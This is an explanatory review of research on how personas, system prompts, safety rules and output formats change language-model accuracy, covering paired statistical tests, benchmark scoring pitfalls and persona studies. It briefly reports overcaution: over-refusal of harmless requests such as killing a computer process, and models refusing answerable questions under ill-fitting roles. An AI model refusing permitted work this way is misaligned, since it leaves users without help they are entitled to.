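# What system prompts, personas and output formats cost a language model in accuracy and helpfulness

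## What does it mean for a prompt to cost capability, and how is the cost measured?

A large language model writes text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Companies that build products on such a model seldom retrain it. Instead, they control it with written instructions, mostly in the system prompt, which comes before the conversation and applies to every user request.

Three kinds of instruction are common. A persona prompt, such as "You are an expert physicist", tells the model to answer as a given person or role. Developers use persona prompts to change the tone and point of view of the answers, and often hope to make them more accurate. A safety rule, such as "Refuse requests that could help someone hurt other people", is meant to change which requests the model answers. A format constraint sets the shape of the answer. For example, a program that reads the model's output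 may need it in JSON, a notation that pairs names with values, as in `{"reasoning": "...", "answer": 42}`. A schema specifies the fields, their order and their types. Developers can ask for the format in the prompt or enforce it with constrained decoding, in which the software blocks, at each step, every token that would break the format.

A system prompt, persona or output format can change more than its author intended. A capability cost is a drop in something the instruction was not meant to change, measured against the same model on the same questions without the instruction. If a developer tells a model to answer as a five-year-old, its wrong answers to physics questions are not a cost, because the developer intended them. Refusing to help someone build a bomb is not a cost either. But if the model also refuses to explain how to kill a frozen computer process, that does count as a cost,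 because the request is harmless. This is called over-refusal, and researchers quantify it with measures borrowed from signal detection theory.

*The Format Tax* (Lee, D'Antoni and Berg-Kirkpatrick, 2026) defines the cost of a format as accuracy on freeform answers, which follow no format rule, minus accuracy under the format. If accuracy falls from 80% to 72%, the cost is eight percentage points. *Capacity, Not Format* (Fan, 2026) subtracts from a slightly different baseline. The baseline prompt in *The Format Tax* gives the model only the task, while Fan's also tells it to think step by step, writing out its reasoning before its final answer.

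A prompt leaves the model's weights, the numbers learned in training, unchanged, so it cannot delete an ability as retraining can, and a developer can remove the prompt later. But it may keep the model from using an ability while it is in place. One way to test this is to keep the requirement and change the arrangement, for instance by letting the model solve a problem in ordinary prose and then put the result into JSON. If accuracy returns, the model had the ability and the original arrangement kept it from using it. Fan calls mathematical knowledge under a heavy JSON schema "inaccessible" rather than absent, and Lee and colleagues likewise suggest that the underlying reasoning ability stays intact. Both infer this from recovered scores, without examining the inside of a model. A wrong answer is equally wrong for the user in either case, but the difference matters to the developer, who may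 be able to recover an unused ability without retraining the model.

### Paired comparison

Suppose a developer puts 100 questions to a model twice, without the instruction and with it, and gets these (constructed) results:

| | Right with the instruction | Wrong with the instruction |
|---|---|---|
| Right without it | 60 | 12 |
| Wrong without it | 4 | 24 |

Accuracy falls from 72% to 64%. If we treat the two percentages as coming from separate samples, each has a standard error (the typical error from using a limited number of questions) of between four and five points. The standard error of the difference is about 6.6 points, so the eight-point drop could easily be due to chance.

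But the samples are not separate. A question that is hard in one run is usually hard in the other, and 84 of the 100 questions came out the same way twice. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives the relevant formula, in which A and B are the scores in the two runs:

Var(A − B) = Var(A) + Var(B) − 2 Cov(A, B)

The last term, the covariance, measures how far the same questions are easy in both runs. The obvious check omits it. Including it lowers the standard error in the example to about 3.9 points without any extra runs. Miller recommends this question-by-question analysis for comparing prompts as well as models.

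For answers that are simply right or wrong, the usual paired test is one that the psychologist Quinn McNemar published in 1947. *When LLMs get significantly worse* (Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues, 2026) applies it to language models and explains that only the questions on which the two runs disagree carry information about which run is better. Here there are 16. If the instruction made no difference, each would be equally likely to favor either run, like the toss of a fair coin. The chance of a split at least as uneven as 12 to 4, in either direction, is 2 × 2,517/65,536, or about 0.077, which is the exact two-sided p-value. By convention, researchers call a result significant when p is below 0.05, so this eight-point drop is not significant, although a drop of that size would matter a great deal in practice.

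With 400 questions and the same proportions, 48 are lost and 16 gained, so the drop is still eight points but p falls to about 0.00008. Even with a fixed number of questions, p depends on more than the size of the drop. Out of 100 questions, losing eight and gaining none gives a p of about 0.008, while losing twenty and gaining twelve gives about 0.22, though both are drops of eight points.

Borderline results also depend on the version of the test. McNemar's original approximation is (b − c)²/(b + c), where b and c are the two counts of disagreement. For the 12-to-4 split it equals 4, which gives p of about 0.046. A one-sided test for losses gives 0.038. Kübler and colleagues use a one-sided test because they study ways of making models cheaper to run and want to detect only losses. An instruction may raise or lower accuracy, so a two-sided test suits prompts better.

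Real data can look much like the constructed case. Fan tested Anthropic's Opus 4.7 on 133 problems from AIME, an American mathematics competition, and the model got 10 right only without the JSON format and 3 right only with it. That drop of 5.3 points (p = 0.092) is only suggestive. But a p-value above 0.05 doesn't prove that an instruction is harmless, because a small study can miss a real drop. If 16% of answers flip between conditions, as in the table, an experimenter needs roughly 3,100 questions for an 80% chance of detecting a true drop of two points. Running many tests also raises the chance of false positives. Lee and colleagues ran 144 McNemar tests on open models, and up to about seven could be expected to fall below 0.05 by luck alone.

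Some flips happen even when the prompt stays the same. Kübler and colleagues ran Llama-3.1 8B Instruct, a small open model from Meta, twice with the same command on 25,282 questions, and 1.3% of the scores flipped. Rounding errors can cause this even at temperature zero, which should make output repeatable. Overall accuracy moved by only 0.02 points because the flips nearly cancelled out. A prompt's effect on accuracy should therefore be judged by the imbalance between losses and gains, since the number of changed answers proves little by itself.

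*Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) distinguishes two sources of noise in evaluations. A model may answer the same question differently on another try, and a different set of questions might have been easier or harder. On HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, two models with about 50% accuracy must differ by 11 points for an unpaired comparison to reach significance. Pairing, which compares the models question by question, lowers that to 8 points, and also averaging over several answers per question lowers it to between 2 and 4. Averaging reduces only the noise from repeated answers, but it helps this much because that noise usually exceeds the noise from the choice of questions in paired comparisons.

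Answers to the same question are not independent, even when the prompt is repeated or reworded, so an experimenter who asks 100 questions under ten wordings of a persona has far fewer than 1,000 independent answers. Miller found that on one reading test, where many questions share a passage, the correct standard error was three times the one calculated by treating the questions as independent. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) accounts for this by resampling whole questions rather than single paraphrases. It also cites a finding by Messing that typical evaluation pipelines report standard errors 40 to 60% too small.

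Timing also matters when a provider hosts the model. Fan reran one JSON condition on Claude Sonnet 4.6 and got 60% and 63%, down from 93% in the original batch. Fan attributes the drop to a change in how the provider served the model. That may be right, but it remains a guess because the other conditions held steady. Either way, the drop is a reason to run both conditions in a comparison at the same time.

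### The benchmarks

A benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks with a scoring rule. Six come up repeatedly in research on these costs:

- MMLU has about 14,000 four-option test questions from 57 school, university and professional subjects.
- GPQA asks graduate-level questions in physics, chemistry and biology, also with four options, and many studies use its 198-question "Diamond" subset.
- MATH is a collection of competition problems at five levels of difficulty with open-ended answers, from which researchers often take a 500-problem sample called MATH-500.
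- MT-Bench consists of 80 two-turn conversations on writing, reasoning and other tasks, which a second language model grades from 1 to 10.
- IFEval tests whether a model follows instructions that a program can check, such as a minimum number of words or a ban on commas, in about 500 prompts.
- XSTest contains 250 harmless prompts that resemble dangerous ones, such as the question about killing a computer process, and 200 unsafe prompts for contrast.

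### Drops that come from the measurement

A model's score can drop without any loss of capability if the scoring program misjudges its answers. On MATH-500, Lee and colleagues first used a program that extracted each answer and compared it with the key. It marked "10%" wrong where the key had "10", and "x = 3, x = 5, x = 7" wrong where the key had "3,5,7". Such errors were more common under format rules than in freeform answers, so they inflated the measured loss. When a language model judged mathematical equivalence instead, the average loss fell from 10.1 points to 6.6. The change was largest for Markdown, a light markup for headings and lists. Calculated from the paper's counts for ten models without constrained decoding, the gap between freeform and Markdown was about 8.4 points under the original scorer and about 1.2 under the judge. Writing a separate extractor for each format would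 not have solved the problem, because some might have been more lenient than others.

A limit on output length can do similar damage. Experimenters cap the number of tokens a model may write, which cuts off any answer that reaches the cap. Fan's full JSON schema has fields for a restatement of the problem, the known values, the approach, each step with its own check, and a final verification, all before the answer. A model can therefore solve the problem but run out of tokens before it states the answer. Truncation explains much of one loss that Fan reports. A product that runs under the same cap would suffer this kind of loss too, but the loss is weak evidence about the model's reasoning. Experimenters can check for truncation by reporting how many answers hit the cap in each condition and rerunning the test with a higher cap.

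Differences in prompt length can also confound a comparison. Fan's baseline instruction has 82 characters and the JSON instruction has 1,774, so comparing them directly changes the format, the length and the amount of work the model has to do. Fan therefore added a third prompt, which asks in prose for the same restatement, values, steps and checks as the JSON prompt but lets the model answer in ordinary text. The gap between the results for these two prompts is a better estimate of the format's effect, though the match is imperfect because the prose prompt has 1,280 characters, about 500 fewer than the JSON one. Persona and safety prompts raise the same difficulty, because comparing a paragraph of safety rules with an empty system prompt tests both the rules and the added length.

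When a task has no answer key, a judge model grades the output, and its scores may depend on style. It might mark down a good essay because the text is full of typesetting commands. Lee and colleagues checked for this on writing tasks that asked for LaTeX, a typesetting language, by having the judge score each response with and without the markup. The scores hardly changed, which suggests that the writing itself was worse, not that the judge was penalizing the markup. Markup can be removed without changing the content, but a persona alters word choice and tone throughout, and those can't be separated from the content. Judge scores for personas therefore need more caution than judge scores for formats.

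### Activation steering

Developers can also change a model's behaviour without instructions, through activation steering. As a model processes text, each layer turns every token into a long list of numbers, its activations, and steering changes these numbers while the model generates. A common method is to record the activations on two contrasting sets of text, such as requests the model refuses and requests it answers, and subtract one average from the other. This gives a vector v that points roughly from one behaviour towards the other. During generation, the software replaces the activations h at a chosen layer with h + αv, where the multiplier α is the steering strength and a negative α pushes the other way. Steering leaves the weights unchanged and experimenters can switch it off at any time, which makes it a natural alternative to prompting. It can also have side effects, such as lower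 MMLU accuracy when the aim was only to reduce refusals. As with prompts, the baseline for measuring these effects is the same model answering the same questions without steering.

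## Does telling a model that it is an expert make its answers more accurate?

OpenAI, Google and Anthropic often encourage users to give a chatbot a role such as "math teacher" or "tax expert", according to Knowledge at Wharton's *Why You Shouldn't Ask Chatbots to Act Like an Expert*. In 2023 one team reported that roles greatly improved performance on reasoning problems, and another reported that some roles also helped with factual questions. But when the second team revised its study with newer models, it found no role that reliably helped. Most later experiments agree with the revised finding, and one group also reports that personas lower accuracy. The evidence that expert personas don't reliably improve accuracy is much stronger than the evidence that they reliably reduce it.

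### The early studies

Kong, Zhao and colleagues (2023), in *Better Zero-Shot Reasoning with Role-Play Prompting*, tested gpt-3.5-turbo, then one of the models behind ChatGPT, on twelve reasoning benchmarks. For arithmetic, they told the model that it was an excellent math teacher and that the user was one of its students. They collected several replies in which the model accepted the role, chose the most fitting one by hand, and placed the role description and that reply before every question. In the comparison condition, the model received only the question.

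Accuracy rose on ten of the twelve benchmarks. It went from 53.5% to 63.8% on AQuA, a set of 254 algebra word problems with five options each, and from 23.8% to 84.2% on Last Letter Concatenation, which asks the model to join the last letters of four words. The model already scored above 97% on the two benchmarks without a gain.

Kong and colleagues attribute the gains to chain of thought, because a model in the role of a teacher writes out its steps. Their results partly support this. On the three benchmarks where the model did not write out steps by default, the role added between 29 and 60 points. On the other nine, where it already did so, the average gain was about three points. Adding "Let's think step by step" to the question also produces the steps, without any role. This raised accuracy on the same three benchmarks, and on two of them it raised it more than the role did. On AQuA,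 however, it left accuracy almost unchanged, at 53.9%, so the role's ten-point gain there needs another explanation.

Part of the reported gain may come from the search for a good prompt. Kong and colleagues tried four versions of the math-teacher prompt on AQuA. The plainest, which told the model it was a math teacher and asked it to answer the question, scored 57.1%. The most elaborate scored 63.8%, which they report as their main result. The last addition to that prompt, a cheerful sentence in the model's reply about exploring the wonders of mathematics, came with six more correct answers. A researcher who picks the best of several prompts on the same questions used for the final score will tend to overstate the benefit, because the best prompt's score is partly due to luck.

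Expertise itself seems to have contributed little. In the same two-message design, the model scored 60.2% on AQuA as a "mathematician" and 59.8%, one question fewer, as either "police" or a "farmer". It did worse than with no role only when the role implied incompetence, scoring 51.6% as a "careless student" and 45.3% as a "math rookie".

*When "A Helpful Assistant" Is Not Really Helpful* (Zheng, Pei and colleagues, 2023) tested roles on a much larger scale. The first version, from November 2023, reported that interpersonal roles consistently improved performance. A later revision, with newer models and a new title, reversed that conclusion. It covers 162 roles, including 112 occupations, with the rest mostly relationships such as mother or friend. The team tested open models from four families on 2,410 MMLU questions from 26 subjects. Some prompts gave the model a role ("You are a lawyer")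 and others gave one to its audience ("You are talking to a fireman"). The control prompt contained only the question.

In a regression across the models, no role was significantly better than the control. Most roles made no detectable difference, and some lowered accuracy, especially in Llama-3 70B. Roles that matched the subject of the question were more accurate than roles from other fields, but only by 0.004, or about four more correct answers in a thousand. So a lawyer persona was slightly better than a doctor persona on legal questions, but this doesn't show that it was better than no persona.

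Zheng and colleagues also looked for the best role for each question. The model often answered correctly with at least one role, and choosing that role every time, with the answers already known, raised accuracy considerably. This is weak evidence that each question has a role that suits it, because a model given 162 attempts at a four-option question will probably choose the correct option at least once if its answers vary for any trivial reason. A better test is to predict the role in advance. The team trained classifiers to do this, but most of their selection methods barely improved on picking a role at random. For the Qwen model, these methods did worse than random.

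The two studies conflict less than they seem to. Most of Kong's gain came from tasks that require several steps, on a model that sometimes skipped them. Many MMLU questions ask for a fact or a short inference, so a persona that leads the model to write out its steps helps less. The age of the models may matter too. Wharton researcher Lennart Meincke told Knowledge at Wharton that people expected personas to help when language models first came out, but that "it matters less today".

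### Personas that help on some questions and hurt on others

An average effect near zero can hide many gains and losses. In *Persona is a Double-edged Sword*, Kim, Yang and Jung (2024) tested GPT-4, GPT-3.5 Turbo and Llama 3 8B on Kong's twelve benchmarks. A model first proposed a suitable job for each question, and the answering model then received a prompt such as "You are a mathematician". They ran each condition three times and averaged the results.

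GPT-4's average over the twelve benchmarks rose from 76.2% to 84.7%. Most of that gain came from Last Letter Concatenation, where accuracy rose from 19.8% to 92.8%. Without that benchmark, the average gain was 2.6 points. Llama 3 already scored 86.4% on the same task without a persona, so it had little room to improve.

The persona raised Llama 3's overall average accuracy by 0.3 points. It lowered accuracy on seven of the twelve benchmarks, a result Kim and colleagues stress, but none of those losses reached three points, and the gains on the other five were larger on average.

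They also counted how individual answers changed on two benchmarks. Of the 254 questions in AQuA, the persona run got 40 (15.75%) right that the neutral run got wrong, and 35 (13.78%) wrong that the neutral run got right. A McNemar test on these counts gives p of about 0.64, so the net gain of five questions could easily be due to chance. Nearly three in ten answers changed between right and wrong. Some would have changed on a second run of the same prompt, but the counts include no such repeat.

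The counts look much worse for the persona on Coin Flip, which asks whether a coin still shows heads after a series of flips. With the persona, the model got 18% of the questions wrong that it had answered correctly without it, and got only 4% right that it had missed, so accuracy fell from 91.4% to 77.4%. Kim and colleagues don't name the model next to these counts, and the drop matches none of their averages. On average, a persona raised Coin Flip accuracy by 9 points for GPT-4 and by nearly 12 for GPT-3.5 Turbo, and lowered it by half a point for Llama 3. The 14-point loss may therefore come from an unrepresentative run.

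Small changes in a persona's wording had large effects on accuracy. For AQuA, the researchers chose three nearly synonymous personas by hand: math teacher, mathematician and math tutor. Llama 3's accuracy varied across the three with a standard deviation of 6.1 points, compared with 2.1 points when a model generated the personas. Three runs give only a rough estimate of a standard deviation, but the choice among near-synonyms seems to have mattered about as much as whether to use a persona at all, which changed accuracy by 4.9 points on this benchmark.

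Prompts with and without a persona succeed on different questions, so Kim and colleagues propose using both. Their method, Jekyll & Hyde, generates an answer with each prompt, and a model then picks the better one. The model compares the answers in both orders, to keep it from favoring whichever comes first. On GPT-4 this raised average accuracy by 9.98 points over no persona, but the persona alone raised it by about 8.5. The published version, *Persona is a Double-Edged Sword* (Kim, 2025), adds that a persona fitted to each question worked better than one persona for a whole dataset. In *Persona Switch*, Kim, Yang and Jung (2026) choose between the two prompts at each step as the model writes.

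### Does choosing a better role help?

If a persona must suit the question, a better way of choosing it might produce the missing gain. Xiao, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Persona Prompting Actually Help?*, tested this on 1,140 open-ended questions about medicine, psychology, finance, law, science and technology. GPT-4o mini answered each question in four conditions:

- with a neutral instruction and no role,
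- with a general expert prompt for the field,
- with a role from a library of 38, chosen by an embedding search, which compares numerical representations of the texts' meanings,
- with a role that Gemini Flash, a Google model, chose from a shortlist that the embedding search supplied.

Claude Haiku 4.5, a small Anthropic model, then graded the answers from 1 to 5 on six qualities without being shown which condition had produced them.

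Answers averaged 4.05 for accuracy both with no role and with the general expert role. They scored slightly lower with a specific role, at 3.99 when an embedding search chose it and 4.01 when Gemini did. Averaged over all six qualities, answers with Gemini's choice scored significantly higher than those with the embedding search's (4.38 against 4.35), but no higher than answers with no role (4.39). Choosing the role more carefully seems only to have made up for the loss from a poorly chosen one.

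The grader rated the answers given in expert roles as deeper but less clear, and these changes largely cancelled out in the average score. Its accuracy scores are weaker evidence than an answer key would provide, because a model can miss another model's factual errors. But a real benefit from the expert roles should have appeared somewhere in more than a thousand questions about the experts' own fields.

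Perhaps a role doesn't help because it doesn't specify what the model should do differently. In *Do Persona-Infused LLMs Affect Performance in a Strategic Reasoning Game?* (2025), Licato, Steinle and Hollis gave language models fifty personas and had them compete in a board game about world conquest. In one version, the model read its persona and directly set weights for a list of tactics, such as attacking when it had at least twice the defender's units. In the other, it answered a personality questionnaire in character, and a formula turned its answers into weights.

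Personas that suggested strategic thinking did better only in the second version. When the models set the weights directly, the weights varied little between personas. Winning a game is different from answering factual questions correctly, but the result fits the idea that a persona works better once something translates it into concrete instructions.

### The claim that expert personas lower accuracy

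Hu, Rostami and Thomason (2026), in *Expert Personas Improve LLM Alignment but Damage Accuracy*, make the stronger claim that expert personas consistently harm performance on tasks that depend on pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from a large body of text. They argue that personas help on tasks that depend on instruction tuning, the later stage in which the model learns to follow requests and write in a suitable style. The paper introduces PRISM, a trained gate that controls when the model applies what it has learned from a persona.

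They tested six open models and twelve personas. Eight personas are experts, one for each MT-Bench category, and the other four are a critic, a safety monitor, a helpful assistant and a compliant assistant. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote each persona text at three lengths: about 150, 75 and 5 tokens. The shortest math persona is "You are a mathematician." The longest includes instructions to double-check every operation and to treat accuracy as the highest value.

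For MMLU, Hu and colleagues showed the model five solved examples and then a question. They measured the probability the model assigned to each of the letters A to D and counted the most likely letter as its choice, without letting it write an answer.

In the comparison of persona lengths, accuracy was 71.6% without a persona, 68.0% with the shortest version (about five tokens) and 66.3% with the longest (150 tokens). These figures are consistent with Qwen2.5-7B, an open model from Alibaba, whose baseline in the full results is 71.7%. With 14,042 questions, the standard error of such a difference is about half a point even without pairing the answers by question, so chance is very unlikely to explain the drop. Most of the loss came with the first few words, which lowered accuracy by 3.6 points, while expanding them to 150 tokens lowered it by another 1.7.

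The baseline included a slight persona, because Hu and colleagues kept Qwen's default system prompt, which tells the model that it is a helpful assistant. This probably matters little, since an empty system prompt changed accuracy by only 0.4 points.

The full results cover five of the six models. Here, Hu and colleagues paired each group of questions with its own persona:

| Model | MT-Bench, baseline | MT-Bench, matched persona | MMLU, baseline | MMLU, matched persona |
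|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 7.56 | 7.53 | 71.7% | 69.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 7.23 | 7.46 | 68.4% | 46.3% |
| Mistral-7B | 8.74 | 7.16 | 59.8% | 58.4% |
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 6.51 | 6.73 | 53.1% | 50.5% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 6.78 | 6.73 | 52.6% | 34.4% |

MMLU accuracy fell for every model, but the breakdown by subject makes it doubtful that expertise was the cause. With Qwen2.5-7B, the matched experts left accuracy unchanged in STEM subjects (68.3%) and the humanities (63.6%). The whole loss came from the social sciences and a mixed group called "Other". Hu and colleagues had no matching expert for these two groups, so they used the helpful-assistant persona, which claims no expertise. The unchanged STEM and humanities scores also conflict with their comparison of lengths, where they report that accuracy fell in all four groups.

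With the helpful-assistant persona, Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy in the social sciences fell from 77.3% to 21.8%, below the roughly 25% expected from random guessing. The same persona lowered its accuracy by only 6.2 points in the "Other" group. A model that had lost some knowledge would still do better than chance, so the social sciences score looks more like the result of favoring one answer letter regardless of the question. This kind of scoring would count that as lost knowledge. But Llama's accuracy also fell by about 14 points each in STEM and the humanities, where it had real expert personas.

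### Ten questions per category

Hu and colleagues report that expert personas raised MT-Bench scores in five of eight categories, including Extraction (+0.65), STEM (+0.60) and Reasoning (+0.40). Scores fell in Coding (−0.65), Humanities (−0.20) and Math (−0.10). These changes, too, match the full results for Qwen2.5-7B best, but only partly. In those results, Extraction rose by only 0.20 and Humanities fell by 0.85.

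Each category has only ten two-turn questions, so a few bad answers can change a score substantially. Qwen's Coding score was 7.40 ± 0.58 without a persona and 6.75 ± 1.0 with one. If these margins are standard errors, the difference has a standard error of about 1.2, nearly twice the drop itself. The rise in STEM and the larger of the two figures for Humanities are each about 1.4 standard errors from zero, and none of Qwen's eight changes reaches two. A question-by-question comparison might give a clearer answer, but on these figures the five gains and three losses could be noise.

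Mistral-7B's losses are too large to dismiss this way. Its scores fell in all eight categories, including by 2.95 points in Math and 2.73 in Extraction. Without a persona, the model correctly gave the probability of rolling a total of at least 3 with two dice as 35/36. With the math persona, it added 3 and 6 and counted "9 outcomes" with a total below 3, though there is only one.

But Mistral's scores also fell in Writing and Roleplay, two categories where Hu and colleagues expect a persona to help. Its baseline of 8.74 is more than a point above those of Qwen and Llama, which makes the size of the drop harder to interpret.

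### Does a persona get in the way of recall?

Hu and colleagues suggest that a persona may put the model into an instruction-following mode that makes it worse at recalling facts. They infer this from which scores rose and which fell, and did not look for such a mode in the models' activations.

Their best evidence is a comparison between models. They rank the models by how far training has optimized them to follow system prompts, with Mistral low and Llama high. Among the three ordinary instruction-tuned models in the table, Llama lost the most on MMLU and Mistral the least, which fits their explanation. But three models are a small sample, and these three differ in many other ways.

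The way Hu and colleagues sort tasks is another weakness. They list reasoning among the abilities that come from pretraining and that personas can damage, but when Qwen's Reasoning score rose, they credited better-structured answers. STEM and humanities questions both require facts, yet one score rose and the other fell. Their explanation can be made to fit either result afterwards, so it doesn't predict much.

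Alternatively, the persona may affect which letter the model picks without affecting its knowledge. The five solved examples teach the model to answer with only a letter, and a system message about being a distinguished scholar may make some letters more likely than others. Experimenters could test this by shuffling the options or letting the model answer in words. If the loss in accuracy disappeared, the knowledge would have been intact. They could also replace the persona with unrelated text of the same length to see whether that causes the same loss.

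### Models trained on reasoning traces

Two of the models in the table, R1-Distill-Llama-8B and R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, were distilled from DeepSeek-R1, which means they were trained on the output of that larger model, which writes a long chain of thought before it answers. On MT-Bench, both models scored higher in Reasoning, Coding and STEM with a persona, and the choice of persona made little difference. R1-Distill-Llama's Reasoning score rose from 5.35 to 6.35 with the reasoning expert, and to 6.24 on average over all twelve personas. R1-Distill-Qwen's Coding score rose from 5.10 to 6.55 with the coding expert, and to 6.33 on average.

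Hu and colleagues point out that most of the distillation data are reasoning, code and STEM problems. They conclude that any long, structured text before a question triggers the extended reasoning that the model learned from those data. On this account, a storyteller persona helps with a coding problem because it is long and structured, regardless of the role it describes.

The small gap between matching and other personas suggests that expertise was irrelevant, but it doesn't show that longer or better reasoning caused the gain. Testing that would require giving the model a text of similar length with no role in it and checking whether its reasoning changed. The gains are also uncertain because the Coding baselines have margins of error of more than a full point. In another category, the writing expert persona lowered R1-Distill-Qwen's Writing score from 7.60 to 6.25. Over all eight categories,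 one model gained 0.22 points and the other lost 0.05.

Both models lost accuracy on MMLU, in one case by 18 points. The scoring method did not let them write out any reasoning, so a persona that improved their reasoning could not have raised their scores. The drop in accuracy remains unexplained.

### No reliable gain, or a reliable loss?

Several independent experiments found that telling a model it is an expert does not make its answers to factual questions more accurate. Zheng and colleagues tried 162 roles and found none that helped, and Xiao and colleagues found no gain in accuracy even with a carefully chosen expert. Basil, Shapiro and colleagues (2025), in *Prompting Science Report 4*, found the same on difficult academic benchmarks, using prompts such as "You are a world-class physics expert". The main exception is tasks on which the model would otherwise skip necessary steps. A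 role can greatly improve accuracy on these tasks, but directly asking the model to reason step by step often can too.

Basil and colleagues also found that personas with little knowledge, such as a layperson or a toddler, often lowered accuracy, which isn't a loss of capability if the developer intended it. Expert personas from the wrong field sometimes lowered accuracy too, and this is a real loss. Some of it may come from refusals rather than a lack of knowledge. According to the Wharton AI & Analytics Initiative's *Stop Telling AI Who to Be*, some models given an ill-fitting role refused questions they could answer.

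The claim that personas reliably lower accuracy rests mainly on the MMLU results of Hu and colleagues, and another experiment on the same benchmark contradicts one of those results. Hu and colleagues found that a persona of about five tokens lowered Qwen2.5-7B's score by 3.6 points. Zheng and colleagues tested 162 roles on the same model, in equally short prompts, and found no significant effect from any of them. Their sample was smaller, but with 2,410 questions the standard error of a difference is about 1.3 points, so a consistent 3.6-point loss should have been significant for many of the roles.

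Hu and colleagues placed the persona before five solved examples and compared the probabilities of four answer letters, while Zheng and colleagues placed it directly before the question. The loss therefore seems to depend on how the experimenter asks the question and scores the answer. All five models in the table are small, with seven or eight billion parameters, and Hu and colleagues acknowledge that they did not test larger ones. Their results show that a persona can lower a multiple-choice score, sometimes by a lot, but not that telling a model it is an expert generally makes it less accurate.

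## What else changes when a model is given a role?

Multiple-choice accuracy measures little of what people want from a role. Someone who asks a chatbot to review a contract "as a lawyer" hopes for a more expert review, and may also want it to be under 300 words. In *How Persona Conditioning Changes Open-Ended Task Execution*, Ji, Lee and colleagues (2026) measured both expertise and how well models followed explicit constraints. A role often made the answers more expert, but all eight models tested became much worse at following the constraints.

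### The same request with and without a role

Ji and colleagues searched two public collections of chatbot logs, ShareGPT90K and WildChat, for conversations in which a user had assigned a role and then asked for a piece of work. They rewrote each request into two versions that differed only in the role, for instance by removing the words "as a data scientist", and discarded tasks that depended on the role. They then added the same one to three IFEval-style constraints to both versions, such as an exact number of sentences or a fixed closing phrase. A program checked the constraints, and a response passed only if it met all of them.

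Qwen3.5-397B, one of the eight models, then played the user for up to five turns. It also graded the quality of the answers in both versions with yes-or-no checklists. The share of items passed was converted to a score from 1 to 5. Each model answered about 1,340 pairs of requests. In the last two columns below, 20 points equal one point on the 1-to-5 scale.

| Model | All constraints met, without → with role | Change | Expert depth | Non-fabrication |
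|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B | 76.9% → 52.4% | −24.5 | +19.8 | −2.5 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 80.3% → 53.4% | −27.0 | +18.5 | −1.6 |
| Qwen3.5-35B | 80.3% → 53.2% | −27.1 | +19.6 | +0.1 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 84.5% → 55.6% | −28.9 | +19.3 | −0.7 |
| GPT-5.4 | 78.4% → 58.3% | −20.1 | +7.7 | +0.9 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 74.9% → 58.0% | −17.0 | −0.2 | −1.0 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 89.4% → 60.1% | −29.3 | +10.5 | −1.6 |
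| Llama-3.3-70B | 89.0% → 58.9% | −30.1 | +1.0 | −0.8 |

The drop in constraint following is far too large to be due to chance with this many pairs. It can't come from a biased judge either, because a program checked the constraints.

Expert depth measures whether an answer goes beyond a generic explanation, for example by weighing trade-offs or covering unusual cases. One user wanted Python code to predict sepsis in patients with brain or spinal cord injuries. Without a role, the model described a generic prediction pipeline. Given the role of a data scientist, it dealt with the shortage of septic patients in the data and warned that giving fluids aggressively, a standard treatment for sepsis, can be dangerous after a brain injury. The expert depth score rose from 1.0 to 4.2.

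The average gains are less certain than they look in the table. Roles made answers longer, and among Qwen pairs of similar length the gain in expert depth was less than half as large (0.46 points on the 1-to-5 scale, compared with 0.97). The gain also depended on which model judged the answers. When Ji and colleagues had four models score 200 pairs of answers from Qwen3.5-397B, it ranged from 0.05 points with Claude Opus 4.8 to 0.37 with Gemini 3.5 Flash. Even with the original judge, the gain was only 0.35 on these pairs, compared with 0.96 on the full set. Sampling error can't explain a difference that large, so the 200 pairs may not be typical of the rest.

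### Unsupported details

Ji and colleagues also state in their abstract that a role "increases unsupported real-world specificity", meaning that the model adds statistics, names or citations that the conversation doesn't support. The judge did not look anything up, so its non-fabrication score measures whether the conversation supports these details, not whether they are true.

The table provides little support for this claim. No model's score fell by more than 0.12 points on the 1-to-5 scale. Five models did significantly worse with a role, two showed no detectable change, and GPT-5.4 did significantly better.

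The stronger evidence is in an appendix, where the judge compared the two answers directly. On this criterion, it preferred the answer written in a role only 22 to 36% of the time. These comparisons cover six models, but not GPT-5.4, the one model with a clear improvement. They also measure how often one answer is better, not by how much.

Longer answers account for the average drop in the Qwen models' non-fabrication score. When answers with and without a role were similar in length, the score was slightly higher with the role, and after a statistical adjustment for length the difference was close to zero. Ji and colleagues conclude that a role leads the model to elaborate, which gives it more chances to add unsupported details. This is a reasonable interpretation, since users who assign a role do get longer answers. But the effect is small. The Qwen models' score fell by 7 to 8 points between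 the first and second turns of a conversation, about three times the largest drop from a role.

They also sorted 321 failures by type and found that about a third were unsupported statistics. All 321 came from answers written in a role, so the count doesn't show that roles make unsupported statistics more common.

The paper's most extreme example shows how the non-fabrication score can mislead. A user asked for a long medical case study of a named woman, with references to images. Without a role, the model refused. As a "Medical Researcher", it wrote the study and later added an unsupported journal citation and a sign-off from a named doctor. Its expert depth score rose from 1.0 to 5.0, and its non-fabrication score fell from 5.0 to 2.6. Much of that drop comes from attempting the task at all, because a refusal contains almost no claims that could be fabricated.

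### Reduced ability or conflicting instructions?

Constraints may be lost because a role makes a model less able to follow instructions, or because the model follows the role instead of the constraint. Ji and colleagues favor the second explanation, and one of their examples supports it well. A user asked for a regular expression, a pattern for searching text, that would find German mentions of a thirteenth-month salary, and banned commas from the response. Without a role, the model returned only the pattern. As an analyst, it added an explanation containing four commas, along with a note that the pattern had none, "as per your instruction". The model was able to follow the rule but applied it only to the pattern.

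The medical case fits the same pattern. The model was in a role, but the passage about the patient's scans that Ji and colleagues quote from its first response contains no commas. The commas appear in the citation the model added later, where the usual format calls for them.

They also report that roles most reduced compliance with constraints on the body of the answer, such as required words, forbidden words and length. Roles had less effect on compliance with constraints on titles and section labels. If roles made models worse at following instructions in general, they would probably have affected both kinds.

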